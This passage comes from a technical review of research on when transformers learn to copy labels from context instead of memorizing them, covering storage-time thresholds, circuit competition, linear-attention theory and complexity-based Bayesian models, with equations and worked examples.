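The two equations determine how long copying takes to appear. While w is small, the term c<sub>2</sub>w hardly matters. Dividing the second equation by the first then gives dβ/dw = w. If w starts at zero and β starts at β<sub>0</sub>, it follows that w = √(2(β − β<sub>0</sub>)), and therefore

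dβ/dt = (c<sub>1</sub>/n) √(2(β − β<sub>0</sub>)) e<sup>β</sup>

Integrating this until β becomes large shows that copying appears when

2 ∫ c<sub>1</sub> dt = √(2π) n e<sup>−β<sub>0</sub></sup>

The right-hand side is the copying time, T<sub>copy</sub>. It is the time copying would take if the network stored nothing, because c<sub>1</sub> would then stay at 0.5 and the left-hand side would equal the elapsed time. (Time here is proportional to the number of training steps.) As the feedforward part stores labels, the left-hand side grows more slowly. If that part eventually stores them all, the left-hand side may level off at a finite value, the storage time T<sub>store</sub>. The network learns to copy only if

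T<sub>copy</sub> < T<sub>store</sub>

A made-up case shows how this works. Suppose T<sub>copy</sub> is 250 and 2c<sub>1</sub> decays exponentially as exp(−t/T<sub>store</sub>).

| Storage time | Time at which copying appears |
|---|---|
| 200 | never |
| 260 | 847 |
| 300 | 538 |
| 500 | 347 |
| 2,000 | 267 |

Just above the limit, a small increase in the storage time makes a large difference to when copying appears. Well above it, copying appears almost as early as it would without any storage.

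The same condition covers the capacity explanation. If the network cannot store all the labels, c<sub>1</sub> never reaches zero, so the left-hand side grows without limit and copying always appears eventually. A very uneven distribution of items can have the same effect even when the network has enough capacity, because the rare items appear too seldom for the network to store them.

To test whether capacity limited their network, Nguyen and Reddy trained the feedforward part alone on lists of 500 to 50,000 items. It stored the labels in finite time throughout this range, which includes the threshold near 10,000. A lack of capacity therefore does not explain why the network started copying.

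The storage time grew in proportion to K<sup>0.7</sup>, so ten times as many items took about five times as long. At the threshold K*, the storage time equals the copying time, which is proportional to the context length n. The threshold should therefore grow as

K* ∝ n<sup>1/0.7</sup> = n<sup>1.43</sup>

Doubling the context length should multiply the threshold by about 2.7.

### Tests of the predictions

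When Nguyen and Reddy trained the original transformer with different context lengths, the threshold grew as n<sup>1.41</sup>. This is strong evidence for their model because they had measured the exponent 0.7 on feedforward networks without attention or context. A fixed storage limit would not explain the result, since a longer context changes neither the number of labels the network must store nor its capacity.

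They also measured the copying time directly by giving the transformer new items at every step, so that it could not store them. The median time grew in proportion to the context length, as predicted, in this transformer and in one with two layers. Some copies of the same network took far longer than others. The formula allows for this because the copying time depends exponentially on the starting match strength β<sub>0</sub>. Lowering β<sub>0</sub> by one unit multiplies the copying time by 2.7 and the threshold by about four.

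Near the threshold, random differences in the starting weights can therefore determine which strategy a network learns. The researchers trained about 250 networks that differed only in their random seed, each on 9,666 items for up to about 450,000 steps. Some learned to copy fairly early, others never did, and few fell in between. Kirsch and colleagues had seen this split in image tasks. According to the model, it occurs because only a narrow range of storage times leads to a long delay.

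Another test used the labels in the context. These are normally random, but the query repeats an item from the context, so its label is slightly more likely to be the more common one. If 55 of the 100 labels are +1, for example, the answer is +1 with probability 55%. Counting labels therefore helps a little before the network can find the matching item. This makes w positive, and a positive w makes β grow.

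With exactly 50 labels of each kind, this clue disappears. The gradient is zero when w and β are both zero, and the network can move away from that point in two directions. If both become positive, it learns to copy. If both become negative, it gives little weight to the matching item and counts the other labels in reverse. This helps slightly, because 49 of the other 99 items have the correct label and 50 have the wrong one, but the network can get stuck with a poor solution.

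Nguyen and Reddy trained about 20 networks on balanced contexts at each of several values of K. The threshold rose greatly, and even with 31,336 items many networks never learned to copy. Balancing the labels changes neither the number of items nor the size of the network, so this result is also hard to explain by capacity.

### How regularizing attention makes copying fade

In the model, copying lasts unless regularization weakens the attention part. Once copying has appeared, the loss is approximately

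A e<sup>−w</sup> + (λ/2) w²

where λ is the strength of a penalty on w. A is the average of e<sup>−m</sup>, where m is the feedforward part's score in favour of the correct label. A starts near 1 and falls as that part stores labels. The factor e<sup>−w</sup> means that copying now slows down storage, because the model already answers the training queries well. But storage continues, and each stored label leaves less for copying to do. The loss is lowest when

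w e<sup>w</sup> = A/λ

For example, the table below shows how the best label weight falls when λ = 0.001. The last column assumes perfect matching and a feedforward score of zero.

| A | Best label weight w | Probability given to the copied label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 64% |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 52% |

Copying fades when A falls to about the size of λ. Without the penalty, w would keep growing, though ever more slowly.

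In the transformer, copying faded when the researchers regularized attention more heavily than the feedforward network. Stronger regularization made it fade sooner, and very strong regularization prevented it from appearing. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that weight decay on the feedforward layers reduced fading, but weight decay on attention alone did not stop it. The model does not directly explain why a moderate penalty on all the weights also preserved copying. Nguyen and Reddy point out that a shared penalty affects both storage and copying, so its overall effect is hard to predict.

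They also tested the assumption that the two scores add. If a network that copies well receives a query with no match in the context, it copies the label of whichever item looks most similar. That label is wrong half the time, so the loss on the recall test is about w/2. On the copying test, the loss is about e<sup>−w</sup>. Together these give

recall loss = −½ ln(copying loss)

so a copying loss of 0.01 should go with a recall loss of 2.3. A matching formula, with the two losses exchanged, applies after copying has faded. The transformer's losses followed the predicted relationship closely.

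### The first Markov chain threshold depends on speed

Gibson and colleagues tested the speed explanation by intervening in training near their first threshold, about 94 chains. With fewer chains, unigram retrieval develops before bigram inference can. The induction head behind bigram inference takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but retrieval takes longer to learn when there are more to store.

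They describe the network's early predictions as a mixture:

prediction = θ × inference + (1 − θ) × retrieval

Training raises θ, the inference circuit's share, when inference predicts the next state better than retrieval does, and lowers it when retrieval does better. Each circuit's gradient is multiplied by its share. At θ = 0.1, for example, the inference circuit receives a tenth of the gradient it would get on its own. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would eventually have predicted better. This account of the competition is simplified and is not derived from the full transformer.

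To slow the learning of bigram inference, the researchers cut the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state to a tenth of its normal size. Bigram inference needs this attention, but unigram retrieval does not. They trained for ten times as many steps to allow for the slower learning. The threshold roughly doubled. A storage limit cannot explain this shift, because reducing the gradient changed neither the network's size nor how it calculated predictions from its weights.

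Giving the second feedforward block a learned vector that identified the chain behind each sequence sped up retrieval, which no longer depended on working out the chain from the context. This change raised the threshold about tenfold. In separate checks, each intervention changed the speed of its target circuit and had little effect on the other circuit.

The second intervention is harder to interpret because it improves both the best performance retrieval can reach and how fast retrieval develops. A network given the chain's identity can retrieve the right probabilities from the first state onwards, which the best predictor without this information cannot do. Slowing inference is the cleaner test of speed, but neither test shows how far a given change in speed should move the threshold.

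### Evidence for a storage limit at a second threshold

With somewhat more than 94 chains, bigram retrieval later replaces bigram inference because retrieval predicts the training sequences better, not because of regularization on attention. This raises the question of whether retrieval would always replace inference with enough training.

To find out, Gibson and colleagues measured the time between the sharp drop in loss that marks the start of bigram inference and the point at which the training loss falls below that of ideal bigram inference. A network can reach such a low loss only by memorizing. The time grew approximately as

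(K<sub>2</sub> − K)<sup>−2</sup>

with K<sub>2</sub> near 7,000. By this formula, going from 1,000 to 4,000 chains makes the wait four times as long, and going from 1,000 to 6,000 makes it 36 times as long. At K<sub>2</sub>, the time becomes infinite, so networks trained on more chains would never switch to retrieval.

The second threshold is an extrapolation. The loss was still falling slowly at the end of training, and no finite run can show that a network will never memorize. In regression, by contrast, Wurgaft and colleagues think the network would probably end up memorizing at every value of K they tested.

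Gibson and colleagues made a separate estimate by counting how many chains a network had memorized. They counted a chain if the network's loss on it was at least 0.001 nats below that of ideal bigram inference, a margin chosen to exclude ordinary fluctuations. They then extrapolated each count to the end of learning. Networks trained on more than about 256 chains were projected to memorize only some of them, and the share fell steadily as K grew. Extending this trend gives a share of zero at about 5,000 chains. The two estimates agree reasonably well, but both assume that a fitted curve holds beyond the data.

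A rough calculation also suggests that capacity matters at the second threshold but not at the first. Each chain has 90 free probabilities, so the 94 chains at the first threshold have 8,460 and the 7,000 chains at the second have 630,000. The network described in the paper has about 91,000 weights. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter in other transformers. At that rate, the network could store about 39 bits for each probability at the first threshold, but only about half a bit at the second.

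However, a network that had only run out of storage capacity would still store some of its chains, though a shrinking share. Gibson and colleagues propose a different limit, where the network can no longer represent the chains distinctly enough and retrieve their probabilities accurately enough to do better than bigram inference.

They tested this on their simplified memorizing circuit, which has an encoder for pairs of states and a decoder that reads the task vector. They looked for the number of chains beyond which this circuit could no longer achieve a lower training loss than bigram inference:

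- Larger task vectors raised the limit roughly exponentially, as long as they had fewer than 100 numbers.
- Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers lowered the limit about tenfold.
- Adding a second hidden layer to the encoder made almost no difference.

The main difficulty therefore seems to lie in retrieving the right probabilities from a task vector, not in encoding the pairs of states.

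### Larger networks also store faster

The decoder experiment does not completely rule out learning speed as an explanation. Each run lasted at most 400,000 steps, so a deeper decoder could have reached a higher limit partly because it learned faster.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the storage capacity of transformers trained on random bits grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. Larger networks also stored a given sequence earlier in training, so capacity and learning speed increased together.

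The networks also became faster at storing sequences during training. After 40,000 steps, the researchers replaced all the sequences with new random ones. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, stored some of the new sequences after training on them only once.

According to the researchers, this happens because attention learns to pass on information that distinguishes any sequence from the others, while the feedforward layers store the particular sequences. When they put the feedforward weights from before the switch into the final network, it recalled the old sequences better than chance, even though its attention weights came from training on the new ones.

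This limits how widely the model of Nguyen and Reddy applies. In that model, the feedforward part receives the query directly and stores labels without help from attention. In a network that has to store whole sequences, attention contributes to both storage and generalization, so slowing its learning could slow both.

### Accuracy on rare classes

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, by Bryan Chan, Xinyi Chen and colleagues, offers a third account, in which the choice of strategy depends on which is more accurate for each input. Their model learns one predictor that recalls labels and another that copies them. A gate, an adjustable weight for each input, determines which predictor the model uses.

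Recall improves as the network sees more examples of a class. For a class with N<sub>x</sub> examples and C possible labels, the extra loss of a good recall predictor is approximately

((C − 1)/2) × ln(N<sub>x</sub>) / N<sub>x</sub>

Copying does not depend on how often the class has appeared, but irrelevant labels in the context limit its accuracy. The paper's theoretical example has ten possible labels and eight labelled items in the context. If four of the eight labels are wrong, the loss from copying is at least 0.13. The loss from recall falls below this after a few hundred examples of the class. A network should therefore use recall for common classes and copying for rare ones, then switch to recall for the rare classes as it sees more data.

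The gate can't be set in advance to pick the predictor that will do better on new data. But each new training example tests both predictors before they learn from it. The researchers prove that standard learning methods can use the results of these tests to approach the best choice for each input.

The test of this account used a two-layer transformer trained on five common classes, which supplied 90% of the queries, and five rare ones. The context contained one labelled example, usually from the same class as the query. Every network trained for 50,000 steps, but the number of different training examples ranged from 64 to about a million. This separated the amount of data from the length of training, which the earlier experiments on fading could not do.

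With more data, copying faded for the common classes first and for the rare classes later. At intermediate amounts of data, the same network copied labels for rare classes and recalled them for common ones. Copying lasted longer when there were 95 rare classes instead of five. When the researchers doubled the noise in the items, copying did not fade, because recall never became accurate enough to replace it. On handwritten characters with 20 common classes and 1,603 rare ones, copying again appeared for the rare classes and then faded as the dataset grew.

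They also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where particular people live. They then asked the same questions with a prompt stating that the person lived in a different city. The original model always answered with the city in the prompt, but the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorized one. New memories can therefore override the context in a real language model, though eight questions are too few to measure how often this happens.

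This account is compatible with a race between circuits, because in both cases the strategy that currently predicts better gains influence. But it leaves out how hard copying is to learn, so it does not explain why networks trained on the same data with different random seeds end up with different strategies, or why slowing down one circuit moves the threshold.

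## Exact theory for simplified attention

If a network is simple enough, researchers can calculate what it will learn without training it. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey et al., 2025) does this for a single layer of simplified attention on linear regression. The theory explains why this network starts to generalize once the number of training tasks (K) reaches the number of coefficients in each task (d), which is far fewer tasks than full transformers needed. Much of this difference arises because the simplified network cannot store individual tasks, only the directions in which they lie.

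### Attention without softmax

Ordinary attention turns its comparison scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to one. Linear attention skips this step and uses the scores themselves as weights. Lu and colleagues also leave out the feedforward layers.

Each example enters the network as its inputs x<sub>j</sub> followed by its output y<sub>j</sub>. The query x has a zero in place of the output. The attention layer scores each example against the query, multiplies the score by the example's output and averages the results. After some rearranging, the prediction is

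ŷ = xᵀΓs, with s = (d/n) Σ<sub>j</sub> y<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>

Here n is the number of examples in the context, and Γ is a d × d matrix that combines the network's weights. (Lu and colleagues drop two further terms that contribute little or nothing to solving the task. They keep one that depends on the average squared output, but it hardly matters when d is large.)

The vector s summarizes the whole context and is a rough estimate of the hidden coefficients w. The inputs have variance 1/d and the coefficients have variance 1, so s equals w on average. Its error in each coordinate has a variance of about

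q = (1 + σ²)d/n

where σ² is the noise variance. Even without output noise, s is inexact because random inputs overlap by chance. Ridge regression, the generalizing predictor G, corrects for the overlap separately in each context. Linear attention has to use the same Γ for every context.

This can be a large handicap. With twice as many examples as coefficients and σ² = 0.01, the formulas give an error of 0.35 for the best possible Γ and 0.02 for ridge. When the noise is as strong as the signal (σ² = 1), the errors are much closer, at 1.50 and 1.41.

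In exchange, the mathematics becomes much easier, because the prediction is linear in the entries of Γ. With two coefficients, for example,

ŷ = Γ<sub>11</sub>x<sub>1</sub>s<sub>1</sub> + Γ<sub>12</sub>x<sub>1</sub>s<sub>2</sub> + Γ<sub>21</sub>x<sub>2</sub>s<sub>1</sub> + Γ<sub>22</sub>x<sub>2</sub>s<sub>2</sub>

Each training sequence supplies the four products and the correct answer, and training only has to find the four entries of Γ. Lu and colleagues find them by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large entries and has an exact solution. This regression fits the network's weights to all the training sequences, while G uses ridge regression to estimate w from a single context.

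### What the matrix has to learn

To solve new tasks, Γ has to turn the summary s into a good estimate of w. Lu and colleagues use uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, so Γ does not have to undo the distortion that correlations or unequal variances would cause in s. The ideal Γ only has to multiply s by 1/(1 + q), which shrinks it towards zero to allow for the error in s. With 200 examples, 100 coefficients and σ² = 0.01, q is 0.505 and the factor is 0.66.

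A network trained on K tasks learns a separate factor for each main direction of those tasks. Let v be the average squared size of the training tasks along one of these directions. With plenty of training sequences, the fitted matrix multiplies that part of s by about

v / (v + q)

At q = 0.505, the factor is 0.89 for v = 4 and 0.66 for v = 1. It is zero for v = 0, so the network ignores any direction in which no training task lies.

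### Three ratios

The theory describes the limit in which d grows while n/d, K/d and N/d² stay fixed, where N is the number of training sequences. Estimating d coefficients takes on the order of d examples, and learning how tasks vary in d dimensions takes on the order of d tasks. Γ has about d² entries, so fitting it takes on the order of d² sequences. The table gives an example.

| Ratio | Value | At d = 100 | At d = 200 |
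|---|---|---|---|
| n/d | 2 | 200 examples per context | 400 |
| K/d | 0.5 | 50 tasks | 100 |
| N/d² | 4 | 40,000 sequences | 160,000 |

In the limit, both networks have the same error. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations with d = 100 closely match the resulting formulas.

### The peak at N = d²

More training sequences do not always help. With unlimited tasks, very long contexts and almost no penalty on Γ, the error on new tasks is

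1 − t + σ²/(1 − t) for t < 1

σ²t/(t − 1) for t > 1

where t = N/d². The table uses d = 100 and σ² = 0.01.

| Training sequences (N) | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.91 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 |
| 9,000 | 0.20 |
| 9,900 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | infinite |
| 11,000 | 0.11 |
| 20,000 | 0.02 |

The error falls, rises to a peak and falls again, a pattern known as double descent. At 9,900 sequences, the network does no better than one that always outputs zero.

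The peak occurs where the number of sequences matches the number of entries in Γ. With fewer sequences, many matrices fit all the training answers exactly, and the tiny penalty selects the one with the smallest entries. Near 10,000 sequences, there is little choice of matrix left, and fitting the noise in the answers can require very large entries. With many more sequences, no matrix can fit all the noise, so much of it averages out. A stronger penalty lowers the peak.

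Lu and colleagues fit the network to a fixed set of sequences. They do not expect the same peak when a network trains on fresh sequences throughout, which is the setup in most of the regression experiments.

### The transition at K = d

To measure memorization, Lu and colleagues subtract the error on seen tasks from the error on new ones. Ridge regression has no such gap, because it treats every task alike. For linear attention with long contexts and plentiful training data, the gap is

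(1 − K/d) × (1 + [σ²/(1 + σ²)] × nd/N) for K < d

0 for K > d

so the critical ratio is K/d = 1. (The paper prints the last ratio, nd/N, upside down. Its formula for long contexts and a corollary in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* both give it this way round.)

The first factor is the average fraction of a new task's squared length that lies outside the span of the training tasks. The network does not use this part of the task. Fifty training tasks with 100 coefficients each span only 50 of the 100 dimensions, so the first factor is 0.5. If the second factor is close to 1, the gap is therefore about 0.5. With 75 tasks, it falls to about 0.25. Once there are 100 tasks, they span the whole space and the first factor is zero.

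The second factor comes from noise in the training answers. In directions without training tasks, s contains only a small error, which Γ can use to fit the noise. Longer training contexts shrink this error, so fitting the noise takes larger entries in Γ, which add more error when a new task lies in those directions. Without a penalty, longer training contexts can therefore make the error on new tasks grow without limit when K is below both d and N/d. A penalty that increases with context length could prevent this. Adding examples only at test time always lowers the error, according to *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*.

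### Memorizing a subspace

Linear attention cannot express dMMSE, the predictor that memorizes individual regression tasks. Linear attention's estimate of the coefficients is Γs, so doubling every output in the context doubles the estimate. dMMSE averages its stored vectors, so its estimate always lies between them. In the earlier example with stored coefficients −1 and +1, dMMSE's estimate was 0.96 for an output of 0.5. Doubling the output to 1 would raise the estimate only to about 1.

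According to the theory, the trained matrix depends on the tasks only through their average and the average products of their coefficients. For example, the tasks (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) form a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives four different tasks with the same averages. With enough training sequences, linear attention therefore learns the same matrix from either set, whereas dMMSE would give different answers for the two sets.

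When linear attention "memorizes", it stores the subspace its tasks span and how strongly they vary within it. Once K reaches d, the tasks span the whole space, so the subspace provides no further information. Storing individual tasks remains useful far beyond that point for a network that can do it. With very long contexts and many stored tasks, dMMSE's gap shrinks in proportion to K<sup>−2/(d−1)</sup>. Halving the gap takes about 11 times as many tasks when d = 8, and about 800 trillion times as many when d = 100. The gap for linear attention eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/K, so doubling the number of tasks halves it.

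### Checks on full transformers

Lu and colleagues also trained full transformers with d = 20, 40 and 80 coefficients per task. They looked for the number of sequences at which a network could no longer fit its training set exactly, and fitted a power of d to this number. The theory predicts an exponent of 2.

| Network | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|
| Linear attention with all its weights | 1.87 |
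| Softmax attention only | 1.66 |
| Two blocks of softmax attention and feedforward layers | 2.13 |
| Three blocks | 2.08 |

All the networks showed double descent. The exponents support quadratic growth for the networks with feedforward layers, but less clearly for softmax attention alone.

Lu and colleagues then varied the number of tasks for the two-block transformer, with n = d and N = 10d². The gap between new and seen tasks approached zero at somewhat fewer than d tasks, and the curves for the three values of d nearly coincided. Lu and colleagues suggest that this stronger network needs fewer tasks than linear attention to generalize.

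This is hard to reconcile with the thousands of tasks that Raventós and colleagues needed in 8 dimensions, but the two experiments differ greatly. At d = 20, the two-block transformer had roughly 4,400 weights and trained on 4,000 sequences, repeated for up to about 10,000 passes. Raventós and colleagues used larger networks and 128 million fresh sequences. A small network with little data may not learn individual tasks well enough to benefit from storing them. The gap also doesn't fully measure generalization, since a network that always outputs zero would have almost no gap.

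The two groups also define the transition differently. Raventós and colleagues tested whether more data moves a network towards ridge. By that test, linear attention has no threshold once N exceeds d². In the formulas without a penalty, more sequences then always lower the error on new tasks, whatever the value of K, and a lower error means the network is closer to ridge, because ridge is the best predictor on new tasks. The theory therefore does not reproduce the main regression result that more data makes networks with too few tasks memorize more.

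The required number of tasks grows roughly in proportion to d both in the theory of linear attention and in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues on full transformers. But the experiments needed about 2,000 tasks per coefficient, compared with one in the theory. The theory predicts proportional growth because d tasks are enough to span d dimensions, and this cannot explain why a transformer still memorizes thousands of tasks when each has only 8 coefficients.

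The theory also has no training time, since it solves for the final matrix directly. It therefore cannot describe transient generalization.

### How many tasks are enough?

In *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) studied nearly the same network but trained it with one gradient step per sequence and a new task for each sequence, so K equals N. They proved an upper limit on how much the network's error exceeds that of the best possible Γ. If all inputs vary equally, this excess is at most d²/N for large N, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

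Lu and colleagues put the transition at d tasks, while this limit suggests about d² are needed. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues never reuse a task, so their number of tasks equals their number of sequences. With 100 coefficients, fitting the matrix takes tens of thousands of sequences, but these can come from a few hundred tasks.

Far fewer sequences are enough if the inputs vary mainly in a few directions. Wu and colleagues replace d² with an effective dimension that counts only the directions that matter at a given amount of data. If the variance halves from each direction to the next, their limit does not depend on d, so they describe the required number of tasks as small even though the matrix has d² entries. Because no task repeats, their analysis cannot show when a network would memorize its tasks.

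They also prove that the best matrix comes close to optimally tuned ridge regression when test contexts are about as long as training contexts. At other lengths, the network can do worse than ridge because the network's shrinkage is set for the training length. Longer test contexts still lower the network's error, but ridge can make better use of the extra examples.

### Uneven tasks and nonlinear targets

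*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* extends the theory to tasks that vary more in some directions than in others. The critical number of tasks equals the number of dimensions in which the training tasks vary. If tasks with 80 coefficients vary in only 40 dimensions, the transition comes at 40 tasks. With long contexts and plentiful data, the error that remains after the transition comes only from output noise and from any part of a test task outside those dimensions. Kwon and colleagues found the same limit with training tasks from several subspaces.

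More training tasks can also increase the error when the test tasks lie in directions that are rare in training. The structure of Γ suggests a reason. As the number of tasks grows, Γ lets through more of s in the common directions, which adds error but no useful information for a test task that lies elsewhere.

When training tasks are few, it can even help to concentrate them in fewer directions than the test tasks, because the network learns the most important directions well instead of learning all of them poorly. The benefit shrinks as K grows, and too much concentration leaves out directions needed for the test tasks.

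The theory also gives a measure of how poorly training and test tasks match. In a two-layer softmax transformer with 20 coefficients per task, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the error across test distributions. A simpler measure that ignores the number of training tasks reached 0.96, so most of the correlation comes from comparing the directions of the tasks.

*What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) considers outputs of the form f(w·x) plus noise, where f is nonlinear. Linear attention learns only the linear part of f, and the rest acts as extra noise. For f(z) = sin z, the linear part accounts for 85% of the variance of the noiseless output. The other 15%, or about 0.064, remains as error no matter how many tasks or sequences the network trains on.

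The transition at K = d still occurs, but the error for K > d settles at this higher level. If f has no linear part, as with f(z) = z² − 1, the network learns nothing useful from the context, and the number of tasks makes no difference.

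## Predicting the shift from loss and complexity

A formula from Wurgaft and colleagues can describe how a network changes during training, which the theory of linear attention cannot. The memorizing predictor M fits the training data better than the generalizing predictor G but is more complex, and the formula compares these two differences. The difference in complexity stays the same as training continues, but the evidence for M builds up. A network can therefore start with G, the simple rule, and later replace it with M, a list of stored tasks.

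Carroll and colleagues explain their regression results in much the same way, but with a different measure of complexity. Both accounts match many of the observed changes, though it is less clear that they explain those changes. Both also conflict with experiments in which networks trained on many tasks never seem to memorize.

### The shorter total description

Suppose someone wants to store N training sequences in as small a file as possible. The file contains a program for a predictor, followed by the sequences, encoded using the predictor's probabilities. An item to which the predictor gave probability p takes −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, so better predictions shorten the encoded sequences. M's program is long because it contains all K tasks, while G's is short but uses more bits per sequence.

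With 64 urns and 8 colours, M's list contains 512 probabilities, or about 16,000 bits at 32 bits each. If M uses 5 fewer bits per sequence than G (a made-up figure), it saves as many bits as the list takes up after about 3,300 sequences, so M gives a smaller file than G only when there are more sequences than that.

Bayes' rule leads to the same comparison. Let C be the length in bits of the shortest program for a predictor, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Give each predictor a prior probability proportional to 2<sup>−C</sup>, so that every extra bit halves it. After N sequences, the logarithm of the odds in favour of M is

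N ΔL − ln 2 × (C<sub>M</sub> − C<sub>G</sub>)

where ΔL is G's average loss on the training sequences minus M's, and ln 2 converts bits to nats.

### From an ideal learner to a network

Real networks learn less from each sequence than an ideal Bayesian would, so Wurgaft and colleagues replace N with a smaller effective amount of data. They assume that the loss approaches its final value as a power law, with an excess of A/n<sup>α</sup> after n training steps. Adding up this excess over N steps gives approximately

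A N<sup>1−α</sup> / (1 − α)

and they take the effective amount of data to be proportional to this sum. With α = 0.5, four times as much training provides only twice as much evidence. (N counts training steps here, which are proportional to sequences when the batch size is constant.)

They also raise each complexity to a power β, since the length of a program may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a transformer to carry out the same computation. The log-odds of M become

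η = γ N<sup>1−α</sup> ΔL − ln 2 × (C<sub>M</sub><sup>β</sup> − C<sub>G</sub><sup>β</sup>)

where γ sets how much the evidence counts. The predicted output of the network is a mixture:

prediction = p × M + (1 − p) × G, with p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−η</sup>)

They call this a hierarchical Bayesian model, because M and G each apply Bayes' rule to the current sequence and the model applies it again to choose between them.

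The derivation is loose in places. The sum measures the excess loss that remains at each step, not the loss that training has removed. The model also uses a single value for the constant γ, although γ depends on the predictor's own loss, which differs between M and G and changes with K. The factor N<sup>1−α</sup> is therefore more a plausible curve with an adjustable exponent than a proven law.

### When memorization takes over

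To see how the mixture changes during training, suppose that α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.02, and the complexity penalty (everything after the minus sign in η) is 10.

| Training steps (N) | Evidence for M | Log-odds of M (η) | Weight on M (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | −8 | 0.03% |
| 90,000 | 6 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 250,000 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 490,000 | 14 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 10 | over 99.9% |

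M takes over when η reaches zero, which happens at

N* = (penalty / (γ ΔL))<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

At α = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so doubling the ratio of the penalty to the loss gap quadruples the time. Adding tasks raises the penalty, because M's list gets longer, and shrinks the loss gap ΔL, because M's predictions come closer to G's. If the penalty in the example rises from 10 to 15 and ΔL falls from 0.02 to 0.015, the ratio doubles and N* goes from 250,000 steps to a million.

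When the number of tasks, K, is small, M takes over almost at once. With more tasks, the network generalizes for a while before it memorizes. With many tasks, the experiment ends before M takes over, so the network appears to generalize permanently. On this account, the task diversity threshold and transient generalization reflect the same boundary, which can be crossed by changing K or by training for longer.

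Wurgaft and colleagues tested the predicted times on the urn task. The time at which M takes over grew faster than linearly with K, as the formula predicts, but the networks took longer than predicted for the two largest values of K tested, 256 and 512 urns.

In the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, by contrast, the step at which the model came closest to ridge regression grew only as K<sup>0.47</sup>. The two results can both be right, because this step marks the start of the turn towards memorization, whereas N* marks the halfway point. An extrapolation to larger K therefore depends heavily on which moment a researcher measures.

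### Measuring complexity by compressing files

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, but the size of any compressed file that reproduces a predictor is an upper bound on that predictor's complexity. For each predictor, Wurgaft and colleagues combined the Python code with any numbers it needs, such as M's table of urns. They removed comments and unnecessary spaces from the code and stored each number as its difference from the one before. Then they ran four standard compression programs and kept the smallest result.

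This measure captures how much storage the tasks need, because M's file grows with K and G's does not. It captures the complexity of the computation less well. The researchers left out the software library that both predictors use, and they note that some of its operations may be easier for a transformer than others.

The exponent β has to make up for such mismatches, and its effect is large. A list of 4,096 urns with 8 colours takes about a million bits, which would give a penalty of roughly 700,000 nats if β were 1. Suppose instead that β is 0.2 and that G's file takes 10,000 bits. The million bits then count as 15.8 and the 10,000 bits as 6.3, so the penalty is only 9.5 bits, or 6.6 nats. With β removed, the model penalized complexity far more than the transformers did. With α removed, it predicted memorization much too early.

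### How closely the model fits

The model has three adjustable parameters, α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them separately for each of their 72 behaviour maps, using 80% of the points on each map and keeping the rest for testing. The table gives the average match with the networks' predictions, and the correlation between the model's weight on M and the relative distance, which measures where a network lies between G and M.

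| Problem | Match with predictions | Correlation with relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Urns | rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

The correlations with relative distance are the more impressive result. M and G often make nearly the same prediction, in which case any mixture of them matches the network well. Relative distance isolates the mixing weight, and the researchers did not use it in the fit. Park and colleagues had earlier described their Markov chain networks by fitting separate weights at every point. That approach would take more than 900 numbers for many of these maps, and it could not make a prediction for a point without first fitting weights there.

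The test points come from the same maps as the fitting points, so this test is easier than predicting a new experiment. The values of α, β and γ fitted to one problem or network do not apply to another.

Three of the classification maps, which used items with 16 coordinates, also needed a correction. Networks trained on few items behaved like M even though M had hardly any advantage in loss. According to the theory, storing a few labels must then be simpler for a transformer than copying a label from the context, but the compressed files for M and G were about the same size. The researchers multiplied the size of G's code by five for these maps, which greatly improved the fit. They chose this number to match the behaviour they were trying to explain, so the improved fit on these maps is not evidence that file size measures the right kind of complexity.

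The shape of the training curves also departs from the theory. If M has the lower loss, the weight on M should eventually reach one, but with a constant learning rate it often levelled off before that. Wurgaft and colleagues compare this to random search methods, which are more likely to find the best solution if they reduce their randomness slowly. Lowering the learning rate during training brought some networks closer to the predicted curve. But in regression, this worked when the learning rate rose to its peak over 500 steps and failed when it rose over 5,000. The formula does not include the length of this rise.

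### Wider networks

Wurgaft and colleagues use the fitted β, which fell as width increased, to explain why wider networks memorize more. They describe the fall as exponential, although their main experiments compare only three widths.

A small change in β can greatly change when M takes over. In the earlier example with files of 1,000,000 and 10,000 bits, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.15 reduces the penalty from 6.6 to 2.7. At α = 0.5, M would then take over almost six times sooner, if nothing else changed.

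However, β is a fitted number, so its fall restates the observation. A lower β would describe faster storage or greater capacity equally well.

### Complexity as the precision of the weights

Carroll and colleagues measure the complexity of the trained network rather than that of a computer program. Their measure, the local learning coefficient, comes from singular learning theory. Sumio Watanabe developed this branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions.

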